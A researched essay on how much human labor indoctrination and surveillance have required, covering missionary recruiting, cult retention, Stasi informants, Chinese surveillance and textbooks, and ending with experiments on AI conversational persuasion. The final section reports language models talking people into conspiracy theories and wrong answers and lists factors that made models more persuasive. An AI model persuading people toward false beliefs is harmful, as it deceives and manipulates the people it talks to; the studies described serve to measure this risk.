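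*Why the Jehovah's Witnesses Grow so Rapidly* (Stark and Iannaccone, 1997) called the Witnesses the most rapidly growing religious movement in the Western world, even though each baptism takes an enormous amount of preaching. The steady-state model suggests how they can grow this way. The average number of preachers rose by about 110,000 between 2022 and 2023. Since there were 269,517 baptisms, roughly 160,000 people, or a little under 2% of the total, must have died or stopped preaching. (This is approximate, since some people start preaching before they are baptized and some return after a break.) To replace those losses at 6,650 hours each, members would have to preach for an average of about 120 hours a year, but they averaged 208. A movement can therefore grow despite very inefficient recruiting if its recruiters are unpaid members and hardly any of them leave.

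The LDS church relies more on full-time missionaries, who are mostly young and serve at their own or their families' expense. Its *2025 Statistical Report* (2026) gives 385,490 converts and 78,596 full-time teaching missionaries, or 4.9 converts per missionary. If missionaries work 60 hours a week, each convert takes around 600 hours of their time, less than a tenth of the Witnesses' figure. Much of the gap probably comes from what each church counts. The LDS figure omits the time of ordinary members who introduce their friends, and the church lists 91,835 new children of members separately from converts.

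It also takes no account of converts who soon stop coming. Cumorah, a website about the church's growth, cites an older estimate by the sociologist Armand Mauss that half of American converts and three-quarters of foreign ones were not attending a year after conversion. If that still held, each missionary would gain one or two attending converts a year, at 1,200 to 2,400 hours each. Church membership rolls hide much of this loss. Religion News Service's *How the LDS Church is growing — and shrinking* (2026) says that the rolls include about 2% of Americans, while only 0.9% called themselves members in a 2025 survey, because most people who leave never remove their names. (Only 161 members took part in the survey, so the exact figure is shaky.)

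More missionaries have not reliably meant more converts. Between 1990 and 2018, converts per missionary fell from 7.6 to 3.6, which implies that the number of missionaries grew by about half while the number of converts fell by nearly 30%. After October 2012, the number of missionaries rose from 58,500 to almost 82,000 in just over a year, according to PBS. Two researchers told The Salt Lake Tribune that members' help in finding people to teach had not kept pace. A church spokeswoman replied that more missionaries generally bring more converts, and that year-end figures were a poor basis for conclusions because the number of missionaries had risen throughout the year.

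In 2025, by contrast, the number of missionaries rose by 6% and the number of converts by 25%, according to LDS Living (2026). Religion News Service suggests that the reasons were a somewhat better climate for organized religion and heavy spending on social media advertising, often under local-sounding names that don't mention the church. If the advertising explains much of the increase, finding people willing to listen mattered more than the missionaries' own hours.

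Some of the time churches spend on recruiting also helps them keep the recruiters. Stark thought missions might do more for the missionaries' own commitment than for the number of converts. Someone who has spent two years defending a faith to strangers, and has persuaded a few of them, would let those converts down by leaving. A church that handed this work to machines would presumably lose that benefit.

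### The dispute over brainwashing

In the 1970s many parents could not believe that their children had freely chosen to join groups like the Unification Church. Some hired "deprogrammers," who kidnapped members and held them until they renounced their faith. After more than 900 people died in 1978 at Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana, officials and journalists took much more seriously the idea that cults brainwashed their members.

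Most sociologists of religion rejected the accusation of mind control. Guests at the workshops Barker studied were not locked in, nine in ten went home and did not return, and more than half of those who joined for over a week had left within two years. Friendship and a search for meaning seemed to explain why the rest stayed. In *Constructing cultist mind control*, Robbins suggested that the accusation had a lot to do with who was making it, since close-knit movements upset parents by acting as substitute families and took young people away from established churches.

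Defenders of the idea replied that a method can coerce some people without working on most. They also pointed to deception, since someone who doesn't know which group is hosting the weekend can't properly consent to what follows. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* describes programs that combine a new worldview, monitoring by peers, and psychological, social and material sanctions. According to the paper, this combination can turn a person into a "highly deployable agent" of an organization. Because this account concerns people who have already accepted the doctrine, the number of guests who leave after a weekend is weak evidence against it.

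The distinction between obtaining and retaining members is central to the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki's 1998 paper on "exit costs," meaning what members would lose or suffer if they left. He quoted another sociologist, Stephen Kent, who called brainwashing a "technique for retaining members not for obtaining members." On this view, the intensive labor goes mainly into people who have already joined. This makes sense because a group that gave every weekend guest months of close attention would waste nearly all of it.

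It is harder to show that anything as strong as brainwashing keeps people in. Stark and Bainbridge studied a group that expected the world to end soon. Their figures, which Everton gives in *Networks and Religion*, show that 14% of the leaders' close relatives quit, compared with 25% of people related to the leaders' relatives and two-thirds of those with no family in the group. Ordinary attachment would produce this pattern without any special technique. But a group that moves converts into a communal house and discourages outside friendships creates this kind of attachment, and Zablocki could fairly count the result as an exit cost. The two sides disagree more about whether to call this coercion than about what happens to members.

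A convert who lived communally and spent six hours a day with other members would have spent over 2,000 hours with them in a year, about as much as the estimate above for recruiting one lasting member. As in the group cell, those hours also influenced everyone else in the room.

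## How many people did it take to watch a population?

A state can spend much less time watching each citizen than a church spends converting each recruit, but it has to cover far more people, many of whom are hiding what they think. East Germany probably took surveillance further than any other country. In 1989 its secret police, the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and between 174,000 and 189,000 registered informants in a population of about 16 million.

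The Stasi had started out much smaller. After a workers' uprising took it by surprise in June 1953, it doubled its number of informants within two years. It had about 16,000 employees in 1956, and it grew fastest between 1968 and 1982, when better relations with the West brought in visitors, journalists and letters. The state's own repression created some of the need for spies. Münkel (2021), in *La Sécurité de l’État*, a collection of essays on the Stasi, explains that people who could be punished for disagreeing spoke very carefully, so officials could not learn what the public thought by asking. The Stasi had to listen unrecognized in pubs and at family parties.

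### Counting the informants

The usual estimate of Stasi informants in 1989 was 174,000 until the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised it to 189,000, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). Of the 189,000, 173,000 worked for domestic units and about 15,000 for foreign intelligence, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi documents. The two totals therefore seem to differ mainly because only the higher one includes foreign intelligence.

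Another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, argued in 2013 that the domestic figure was too high because it included two groups who did little informing. About 30,000 of those counted were people who lent the Stasi a room, an address or a telephone so that officers could meet or contact informants in private. About 33,000 more were known supporters of the regime, often managers or officials, who mostly told the Stasi what they might have told it anyway as part of their jobs. Without these groups, the domestic total falls to about 110,000.

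BStU, the agency in charge of the Stasi's records, tested this objection against the files and published the results in *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). Its researchers looked up 872 files on secret meeting places and could use 502. In 49% of those they found no real informant, because Stasi employees had rented the place themselves under a cover story or arranged to use it through another institution. This supports Kowalczuk less strongly than it looks, because the Stasi had moved most such files into a separate category by the end of 1984, so they probably were not in the 1988 statistics behind the 189,000. Officers also had a chance to destroy files selectively in the fall of 1989, and may have destroyed more of those that named real people.

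The agency also read the files on all 144 regime supporters registered with one district office. About 30% had reported on people from their private lives, more than a third had reported only on work matters, and 13 files contained no reports at all. The agency kept the last two groups in the total. It was more worried about dormant files, which officers had left untouched for long periods but which were still counted as active in the statistics. The number of people informing at any one time was therefore almost certainly below 173,000, but nobody can say by how much.

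Hitchcock repeats a much larger estimate of one agent for every 6.5 East Germans, or about 2.5 million people. Even the 250,000 or so employees and 620,000 informants who served at any point in the state's forty years total only about a third of that. The estimate could make sense only if it included everyone who occasionally passed something on. Many people certainly did. In an essay in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (Spiekermann, 2014), the historian Gary Bruce describes "contact persons," such as factory managers, school principals and landlords, who regularly talked to officers without being on the books. In one district, at least 40% of monitoring operations began with their tips or the inspection of mail. But officers did not register them as informants, so any national total is guesswork.

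### What it took to run an informant

The figure of 91,015 employees overstates how many people did the watching, because it includes passport inspectors, night watchmen, and saleswomen in the compound where the party leaders lived. Bruce studied two rural district offices. The one in Perleberg, a district of some 90,000 people, had 53 employees in 1989, and 24 of them dealt directly with surveillance. They ran about 624 informants, or 26 each. (Elsewhere in the essay Bruce gives 18 officers, which would make it 35 each.) In Gransee, 17 officers ran about 414 informants, or 24 each.

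East Germany had more than 200 of these offices, with an average of nearly 50 employees each by 1989. Together the offices employed roughly 10,000 people, or a ninth of the Stasi's staff, and ran more than half of its informants.

A handler began by studying the candidate's character, interests and circumstances, and usually looked for something compromising. A candidate who agreed wrote out a pledge by hand, which included a code name. The two then met in private, often in one of the borrowed flats. The handler gave instructions, heard the informant's report, tried to calm any scruples, and wrote up the meeting afterward. One such write-up from June 1989, which Stasi-Mediathek describes, deals with how an East German archivist code-named "Zentrum" should handle an upcoming meeting with a director of West Germany's federal archive.

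Most informants did not meet their officers often. Perleberg recorded between 2,168 and 2,787 meetings a year in the mid to late 1980s, or about four a year for each informant and two a week for each officer. If a meeting took four hours, including preparation, travel and paperwork, meetings filled only about a fifth of an officer's working year. Officers presumably spent the rest vetting candidates, following up tips, investigating suspects and keeping files.

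If Perleberg's officers had done nothing but work with informants, each informant would have taken 77 hours of their time a year. Figures in a secret dissertation written at the Stasi's own college (Amm, Graessler and Schwarz 1972) imply a similar amount for lead informants, who ran other informants on an officer's behalf. An officer needed about 40 hours a month to supervise a full-time lead informant, and between them they did about 160 hours a month of work with informants. Each full-time lead informant had 20 to 25 people, so this comes to 77 to 96 hours per informant a year. By coincidence, this is close to the estimate above for the time a Chinese cadre spent on each member of a study group.

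The dissertation recommended using lead informants partly because officers would have fewer evening meetings and a better family life. But in its survey, 71% of full-time lead informants did not have enough flats to meet in, so the Stasi was short of meeting places as well as officers' time.

Much of this work produced little. Officers earned bonuses and promotions by recruiting informants and meeting them often, so they recruited whoever was easiest to get. About half of all informants belonged to the ruling party, compared with one in five adults. Stasi leaders complained about this because people knew who the party members were and spoke carefully around them. Only about 4,000 informants, or 2%, had the job of infiltrating groups the Stasi considered hostile.

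Historians disagree about how willing the informants were. Müller-Enbergs found that most acted out of political conviction and that blackmail was rare, but Bruce found many cases of pressure in the district files. When one teacher asked to stop because spying conflicted with his Christianity, his officer asked whether he liked his teaching job. The teacher became visibly nervous and continued informing. The Stasi warned in its guidelines that people recruited under pressure made bad informants, so an officer who met his quota by threats might have gained very little information.

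False positives also used up labor. In the 1950s, a 70-year-old man told the Stasi that his cleaning lady was a Western spy. Officers investigated for a year before concluding that he wanted revenge because she had refused a physical relationship with him.

### The Gestapo and the KGB

The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, was far smaller than the Stasi. Bruce gives it 7,000 employees before the war, for a population more than three times East Germany's, so it had at most one employee for every 7,000 people. Many writers give one per 2,000. The journalist John Koehler got that ratio in a 1999 book by using the Nazi hunter Simon Wiesenthal's figure of 40,000 Gestapo men for 80 million Germans, according to Publishers Weekly's review, *Stasi*. The Stasi had one employee for about every 180 people. If the share of its employees who did surveillance was the same overall as in Perleberg,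 it had one surveillance employee for about every 390 people.

The usual explanation, which is partly right, is that ordinary Germans brought accusations to the Gestapo unprompted, whereas the Stasi had to recruit informants. But this exaggerates the contrast. In 1955, just after the Stasi had doubled its number of informants, 30% to 50% of its major operations against suspected opponents still began with anonymous tips.

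The KGB had about one full-time agent for every 583 Soviet citizens. Writers often give 5,830, as Hitchcock does, because someone misplaced the decimal point. Kirkus Reviews' *Stasi*, another review of Koehler's book, gives the wrong ratio alongside the numbers behind it, 480,000 full-time agents and 280 million people, which work out to 583 people per agent. The historian Jens Gieseke, in the collection Münkel edited, independently gives a similar figure of almost 600 inhabitants per KGB employee. The Stasi therefore had a little over three times as many staff per person as the KGB, not thirty-odd times as many.

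### China's informants and watch lists

China has a much larger population to watch and, for its size, very few secret police. The political scientist Minxin Pei, who wrote the 2024 book *The Sentinel State*, told Kuo, in *‘The Sentinel State’*, that the domestic security branch of the Ministry of Public Security probably has about 100,000 agents, or one for every 14,000 people. The Stasi's full-time staff came to about 0.6% of East Germans. Pei puts the same share of China's population at 8.4 or 8.5 million, though it is nearer 8 million if the Stasi's share isn't rounded up to 0.6%. China has only about 2 million uniformed police of all kinds.

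This comparison overstates the gap, since the Stasi figure includes foreign spies and night watchmen, while the 100,000 leaves out China's Ministry of State Security. But even if we count only Stasi staff who did surveillance, assuming their share was the same everywhere as in Perleberg, the equivalent for China would be about 3.6 million.

China has not limited its use of informants to the same extent. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that *xinxiyuan*, the most general type of informant, make up 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. East Germany's domestic informants were about 1.1% of its population, at the top of that range. Pei's estimate also excludes the specialized informants whom the police recruit themselves.

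If China's 100,000 agents ran all these informants, each would have around 100 to 150, compared with 26 for an officer in Perleberg. Local party cells seem to run them instead, under party committees that oversee the police and courts at every level of government. Universities, state-owned companies and neighborhood committees also keep watch on the people they deal with, and some pay for it out of their own budgets. Pei calls this "distributed surveillance." The party can get most of the informants to work without pay because it has so much influence over people's jobs and prospects.

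Pei told Rachel Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that only about 3% of the information from *xinxiyuan* counts as "enemy intelligence," such as what a known dissident is doing. The rest is about what is going on in society, including possible trouble. Of the spies the police run directly, about 10% infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40% watch places such as railway stations and libraries, and the others pass on whatever they hear. Those percentages come from a single police gazetteer from Shaanxi province, so they may not hold elsewhere.

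China also assigns paid attendants to "grids" of about 1,000 people each. The attendants patrol with smartphones and report problems ranging from sanitation to unrest. Covering the whole country this way would require about 1.4 million attendants.

The authorities most closely watch the people on two lists, called Key Populations and Key Individuals. Besides people they see as political threats, the lists include repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities. Pei estimates that the lists cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, and describes this as slightly under 1% of the population, though the low end is closer to 0.5%. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the annual meeting of the national legislature, local authorities may assign a team of five to watch one important target. Doing this for everyone on the lists would take 36 to 64 million people. Even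 if all 2 million police officers did nothing else, they could cover only about 400,000 targets.

Pei pieced these numbers together from local yearbooks. China has nearly 3,000 counties and similar districts, and most publish an annual volume on the achievements of local government, including the police. The entries are brief, but officials sometimes let slip a sensitive number, such as how many informants they have. Pei used the numbers from those places to estimate the numbers for the whole country.

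These places may not be typical. Local officials also have a reason to exaggerate in a book about their own achievements, and some informants on Chinese lists may be inactive, as some in the Stasi's files were. Pei calls the informant figure a rough estimate. It seems good enough to show that China has millions of informants, but not whether it has more or fewer per person than East Germany had.

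### Is labor or technology the backbone?

Pei argues that Chinese surveillance relies mainly on labor and organization, and that technology such as facial recognition and big data supplements them. People can defeat a camera with a mask and a hat, or leave their phones at home, but they can't easily tell which colleague is an informant. Someone also has to check where people on the watch lists are and coordinate the agencies involved. The party handles this coordination through a yearly round of meetings, starting with a national conference that sets the security agenda. Pei doesn't think technology saves much money either, because cameras need constant cleaning in a dusty country and networks need repairs and upgrades.

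If he is right, other governments can buy Chinese equipment but can't easily copy the results, since few have a party with members in every workplace and neighborhood. Olivia Cheung, reviewing *The Sentinel State*, calls the importance of the party's organization "well-proven."

The evidence on technology is weaker. As Pei acknowledges, nearly everything outsiders know about high-tech surveillance comes from procurement records, which show what equipment the authorities bought but not how they use it. Yearbooks seem more likely to mention informants than classified software, so a study that relies on yearbooks could easily make labor look more important than it is. Pei also says technology makes the system more powerful than the Stasi was, since police in Shanghai can locate a traveler from Beijing as soon as the traveler turns on a phone. Xinjiang, where the authorities have automated much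 more of the monitoring, may fit his account less well.

Another possible reason surveillance in China relies mainly on people is that no machine could do the informants' work when Pei was writing. His evidence is about how China watches people now, and the blind spots he describes are mostly those of cameras and phone tracking, so we can't infer much from them about software that can read messages or hold a conversation.

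Pei thinks the system works well only while it has few people to watch. If a slump drove another 1% of the population, about 14 million people, into protest or other activity against the government, he says, that could overwhelm the system. It would at least double the watch lists. The same slump would leave local governments, which pay about 85% of domestic security costs, with less money for surveillance. Pei's prediction is an informed guess, because nobody outside the system knows how much spare capacity it has. But the work of checking on people in person probably grows with the list, and officials could hardly double their staff in a few months.

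The protests against COVID lockdowns in late 2022 surprised Beijing, even though China had recently expanded its grids to cover all residences. Pei told Rachel Cheung that the protests began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and that local officials lost time waiting for instructions. He thinks the system is good at following known threats but can't foresee unknown ones. More watchers might not have helped much, because the protesters were angry about a policy that affected nearly everyone, and most of them had presumably never been on a watchlist. The Stasi had far more officers per person, but it did not save the East German government in 1989, when the state failed to use force. Pei expects the party to turn to harsher repression if surveillance stops working in China.

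## Was labor what held indoctrination back?

Labor was the main limit on indoctrination only if more hours from persuaders would have won more adherents with nothing else changed, and if no cheaper method could have done the same job. For example, a shortage of tutors hardly matters if a textbook changes minds as well as a tutor does. Prisons, churches and secret police all used a great deal of labor, but that alone doesn't show that a lack of labor held them back.

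Nobody has run the ideal test, which would randomly assign extra persuaders to half of a large group of similar towns. Some historical comparisons come fairly close, and they only partly support the premise that labor held indoctrination back.

### Schools and radio

Labor may not have held indoctrination back, because governments already had cheap ways to reach millions of people. China's Ministry of Education had said that schooling should form "a correct worldview" in students, and between 2004 and 2010 high schools adopted new politics textbooks, in different years in different provinces. Two students from the same province who started high school a year apart could have studied different books for three years and taken different exams. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used these differences in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017) to isolate the effect of the books. They surveyed nearly 2,000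 undergraduates at Peking University and compared the gap between year groups in provinces that had switched with the gap in provinces that had not.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and considered China more democratic. They were also more wary of free markets and of unconstrained democracy, as the government intended. These shifts were around 10–20% of a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 15% would move the average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. On the median question, the new books persuaded about 8% of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's view. Cantoni and colleagues cite comparable rates of 3–8% for Fox News in the United States and 4–5% for Serbian radio in Croatia.

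The books did not always work. Students' views on the environment moved in the opposite direction to what the government wanted. Their sense of national identity and their political activity didn't clearly change, although undergraduates have few chances to be politically active in China.

It seems unlikely that much of the change in the students' answers came from learning which answers were safe. They answered privately online, and 65% of them gave local governments mediocre or poor marks for trust. The new books also had no effect on their trust in banks, foreign investors or people in general, so the students had not just become more agreeable.

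Schooling takes labor too, and provinces switched to the new books only once they had trained their teachers. Suppose a teacher gives a class of 50 three hours of politics a week, for 40 weeks a year over three years, or 360 hours in total. If 25 of the students would otherwise have disagreed with some official view and 8% of them come around, the teacher has changed two minds on that point, at 180 hours each. The same lessons also cover many other points, and the old books had needed just as many hours of teaching, so the extra labor was mostly writing and retraining. Even 180 hours is far less than the roughly 2,000 hours the Unification Church spent on each lasting member. The results aren't equivalent, though, because the church's recruits gave up their jobs and homes, while these students only answered a questionnaire differently.

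Nazi schooling had a stronger effect. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 covering 264 towns and cities. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to all three questions that the surveys asked only about Jews. Among Germans born in the 1930s, the share of committed anti-Semites was 5.8 percentage points higher than the 3.6% among everyone else, after adjusting for factors such as education. By then, Germans had a strong reason to hide such views, so the true shares may have been higher.

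Indoctrination had a larger effect where its message was already familiar. Between 1890 and 1912, several small parties ran on anti-Semitic platforms. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that being born in the 1930s raised the share of committed anti-Semites by about 4 percentage points even in places where those parties had won no votes, and by about 8 points where they had won 10% of the vote.

Voigtländer and Voth also checked whether the effect was larger in towns with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head. They found no such difference, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out more than a small one. The party-member result is probably the closest there is to a direct test of the labor premise, since a town with more members presumably had more people to spread the doctrine and silence its critics. But many members did little of either, and every town already had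 compulsory schooling and the Hitler Youth. The result suggests that extra persuaders added little to a program that already reached every child. It can't show what would have happened in a country short of teachers.

Radio seems to have mattered more for adults, at least in the short run. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues found in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) that Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio access while the Weimar government was broadcasting news favorable to itself. The effect reversed during a campaign of about five weeks after Hitler became chancellor and took over the broadcasts. Whoever controlled the transmitters could therefore move some votes in a few weeks with very few staff. Later, Nazi radio incited anti-Semitic acts in places with a history of anti-Semitism, but it backfired in places without one. These findings don't contradict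 Voigtländer and Voth, who measured the beliefs of people who had been children at the time, half a century later.

Defenders of the labor premise can reply that these effects fall well short of conversion. The textbooks changed attitudes modestly, and the Nazi message worked best on the young and on people in places that were already prejudiced. There is no sign that either turned committed opponents into believers. This reply seems right to me, but it rests on a lack of evidence, because none of these researchers followed committed opponents. The Nazis imprisoned or killed many of their opponents and did not need to persuade them.

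### Why more labor might not have helped

Intensive methods often failed even when labor was plentiful. Prisoners in Chinese group cells got thousands of hours of attention, yet few left as convinced Communists, and most of those soon returned to their earlier views. This suggests that low success rates and relapse, rather than a shortage of persuaders, limited indoctrination.

A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that labor wasn't the constraint. In the model, N = Hp/(hr), so doubling the labor H raises membership N exactly as much as doubling the success rate p or halving the dropout rate r. When the success rate is low, each convert takes more labor, so an organization might need more of it.

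Whether more labor would help depends on why the success rate is low. If a single round of recruiting converts 5% of people, the result alone can't distinguish between two explanations. Everyone may have a 1 in 20 chance of converting at each serious attempt, in which case ten rounds would convert about 40% of the population, ignoring dropouts, and labor would be well worth adding. Or one person in 20 may be ready to convert and the rest never will, in which case the next nine rounds would convert no one.

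The evidence points to something in between, probably closer to the second case. The prisoners who converted in Peking had sympathized with socialism for years, and people with weak outside ties were the most likely to join the Unification Church. But someone who ignores a recruiter one year may listen the next, after a divorce or a lost job, and an organization with more recruiters is more likely to reach them when they would listen.

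Skilled persuaders may have been much scarcer than labor in general, as the contrast between the Peking prison's staff and the lecturers in Korea suggests. If skill raises p, a shortage of skilled persuaders could hold indoctrination back even where there are plenty of unskilled ones. This is plausible, but the Peking prison may also have held prisoners who were easier to persuade, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

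Another reply is that relapse was itself a labor problem, because usually nobody kept up the pressure after the prisoner went home. But in Germany, many people born in the 1930s, who were at most 15 when the Nazi regime fell, still held its views of Jews some fifty or sixty years later, without any official program to maintain them. Voigtländer and Voth also found more anti-Semitism among people born after 1945, and even after 1975, in the towns where the indoctrination had worked best. Parents and neighbors had apparently passed it on without anyone organizing them. Lasting belief may therefore depend less on how many hours persuaders spend than on the age at which people learn a doctrine and whether those around them share it.

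### Drafted labor and public conformity

A government short of persuaders can also draft them, often without pay, from the people it wants to indoctrinate. China did this on a huge scale, if the party's claim that it could mobilize 15% of the population is even roughly true. The sociologist Martin King Whyte examined the resulting study groups in *Small Groups and Political Rituals in China* (1974, reissued in 2022).

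Whyte could not do fieldwork in China, so he interviewed 101 recent refugees in Hong Kong in 1968–69. He compared their accounts with party pamphlets from the early 1950s that explained how the groups should work. The groups gave China a way around the shortage of persuaders, but their success varied with the setting and the leadership, and persistent obstacles kept them from unifying society as the party had hoped. Refugees are probably more critical than people who stayed, but Whyte's conclusion is similar to Schein's.

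More sessions may not have helped either. *Group Self-Criticism Rituals and Deviance Deterrence in the People's Republic of China* (Lee, 1988) surveyed Chinese citizens living temporarily in the United States. Their groups had typically met about once a week and dealt with everything from mistakes at work to adultery and stolen bicycles. People whose groups held self-criticism more often were no more likely to think that it deterred wrongdoing. Their opinions depended instead on whether the group was close-knit and whether they took part voluntarily. The survey measured only opinions, its respondents were hardly typical of China, and it concerned misconduct more than belief. Still, it is one of the few attempts to check whether more of this labor had more effect.

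Drafted participants may have only pretended to believe what they said, which would have made their hours of little use. If so, the shortage was of sincere people, and a government can't create those by decree. But it is hard to know how many were pretending.

The economist Timur Kuran (1989) used preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise people. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, and their silence makes the opposition look even weaker. Imagine ten coworkers, one of whom always speaks out. Two others would join if they saw two people speaking out, a fourth needs to see three, a fifth needs to see four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see nine. At first, only one person speaks out. Now suppose nothing changes except that one of the two who needed to see two people becomes slightly angrier and needs to see only one.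 That person joins, which makes two dissenters, so the third joins, then the fourth, and so on until all ten have spoken out.

Kuran applied this to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that people who hid their opposition had misled "everyone, including themselves" about whether an uprising could succeed. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that even Lenin, a few weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, told an audience that he would never see the great revolution. Walder's *The decline of communist power* (1994) lists deeply eroded commitment to the official ideology and widespread cynicism among the trends that led to the collapse of communist governments. Decades of schooling, meetings and newspapers had evidently not prevented that erosion or cynicism.

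Some of the people who conformed may have believed what they said. The surveys of Peking University students and older Germans suggest that official teaching can change what people say even in private. But full attendance at study groups and the absence of protest are very weak evidence of belief. Kuran's argument also suggests that conformity can take little labor. Once most people are silent, each person's silence discourages others from speaking, and the government only has to punish the few who do. But the government then can't easily tell how much support it really has.

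### Which aims needed the labor?

Many governments would settle for less than conversion, which means getting people to believe a doctrine. They would accept conformity, where people say and do what the doctrine requires whatever they think, or deterrence, where people are too afraid of the consequences to oppose the government.

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that many modern autocrats do not try to convert citizens to an ideology. Stalin and Mao relied on open terror and an official ideology, but many of their successors hold elections, leave some critics alone, and manipulate the news so that citizens will think them competent. Such an autocrat has little need for group cells, because a friendly television station is enough. The argument describes a general trend with important exceptions. China's textbook reform,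 for example, explicitly aimed to shape what a generation believed.

A small change in opinion can be useful to such a government. Cantoni and colleagues note that, in a separate survey of educated people in mainland China, those who trusted local officials more were less likely to have joined a demonstration or refused to pay taxes. If the relationship is causal and also holds for students, the new textbooks would make them 15–20% less likely to do either. Only about 3% of people in that survey had joined a demonstration, so the reduction in demonstrators would be around half a percentage point, but a government that fears protest might still consider the textbooks well worth their cost.

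The claim that labor held indoctrination back is strongest for adults who start out indifferent or opposed. No mass method has a good record of converting them, and the methods that sometimes worked took hundreds or thousands of hours per person. Even with these adults, more persuaders would have helped only if enough people were open to persuasion, and the evidence on that is mixed. The claim is much weaker for children, because one teacher can reach a whole class and the state can make children attend.

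The case that labor held indoctrination back is also fairly weak when the goal was conformity. Governments got people to repeat the approved phrases by drafting their colleagues to run the meetings and by punishing those who refused. Better persuaders might have made people more sincere, but governments didn't need them to get people to say the phrases.

Deterrence depends on watchers and force, and hardly at all on persuaders. A government may need few watchers to frighten people in general, as the small size of the Gestapo suggests. It needs far more of them to follow particular people, as China does with important dissidents, or to discover a plot in advance.

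## Can AI conversation change beliefs, and at what cost?

Believers in conspiracy theories are a useful test of whether AI can persuade adults who start out opposed, because many psychologists doubted that one conversation could change their minds. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had believers discuss their theories with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which argued against the theories. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, and the change lasted for at least two months. By comparison, China's new textbooks shifted students' attitudes by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in three years.

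### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed parts of the method one at a time to find out why it worked. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. A model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. With the standard method, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6.

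Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, nor did presenting the exchange as a debate, halving the length of the AI's replies, or instructing it to inform people instead of persuading them. Each of these groups had only about 130 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. Removing the evidence did make a difference. When the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning, it told more stories and appealed more to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

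A second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and 903 people. Belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who chatted about something unrelated. Of those who had started on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% in the unrelated chats. This is probably the closest these experiments come to a conversion rate, and it is far above the roughly 4% of workshop attendees the Unification Church kept. But it only means that people who had thought a theory probably true thought it probably false a few minutes after hearing the case against it.

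Having friends who shared the belief did little to preserve it. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most, the conversation still lowered belief by about 7 points relative to the unrelated chats. This is a little surprising because friends mattered so much in religious conversion, but people who live in a communal house have much stronger ties than relatives who all doubt the moon landings.

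The AI also did not need any special authority as a machine. In an experiment with 955 people, reported in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the model reduced conspiracy beliefs equally well whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, go further and conclude that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI.

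In all these experiments the AI had the better evidence, whereas an indoctrinator often would not. But the method seems to work for falsehoods too. In a later experiment, Costello and others used language models to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, and in the quiz experiment described below, a model talked people into wrong answers.

### Moving opinions on politics

The largest experiments are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people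 who had no persuasive conversation. The leading models of the time typically shifted agreement by around 8 to 12 points. A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Voters changed their views less when the question was whom to vote for. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a chatbot supporting a person's own candidate had little effect, while one supporting the other candidate moved people by 2.3 to almost 4 points.

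Rand's team told Scientific American that the effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. They also reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about legalizing psychedelic drugs. One likely reason is that Americans had heard about Trump for years but had thought much less about psychedelics. If so, AI should be better at shaping opinions on unfamiliar subjects than at changing settled loyalties, which roughly fits the history of indoctrination.

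*The AI's Poker Face (2026)* describes spoken conversations with a model that shifted people's opinions, compared with a control group, even when the model had no instructions to persuade. The size and direction of the shift depended on the stance the model took.

### What made the models persuasive

Before these experiments, people worried mainly that bigger models would be more persuasive, or that AI would tailor its arguments to each person. Both turned out to matter less than how developers trained and instructed the models. Hackenburg and colleagues report the following gains, in points on the 0–100 scale:

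| Change | Extra effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, for leading commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

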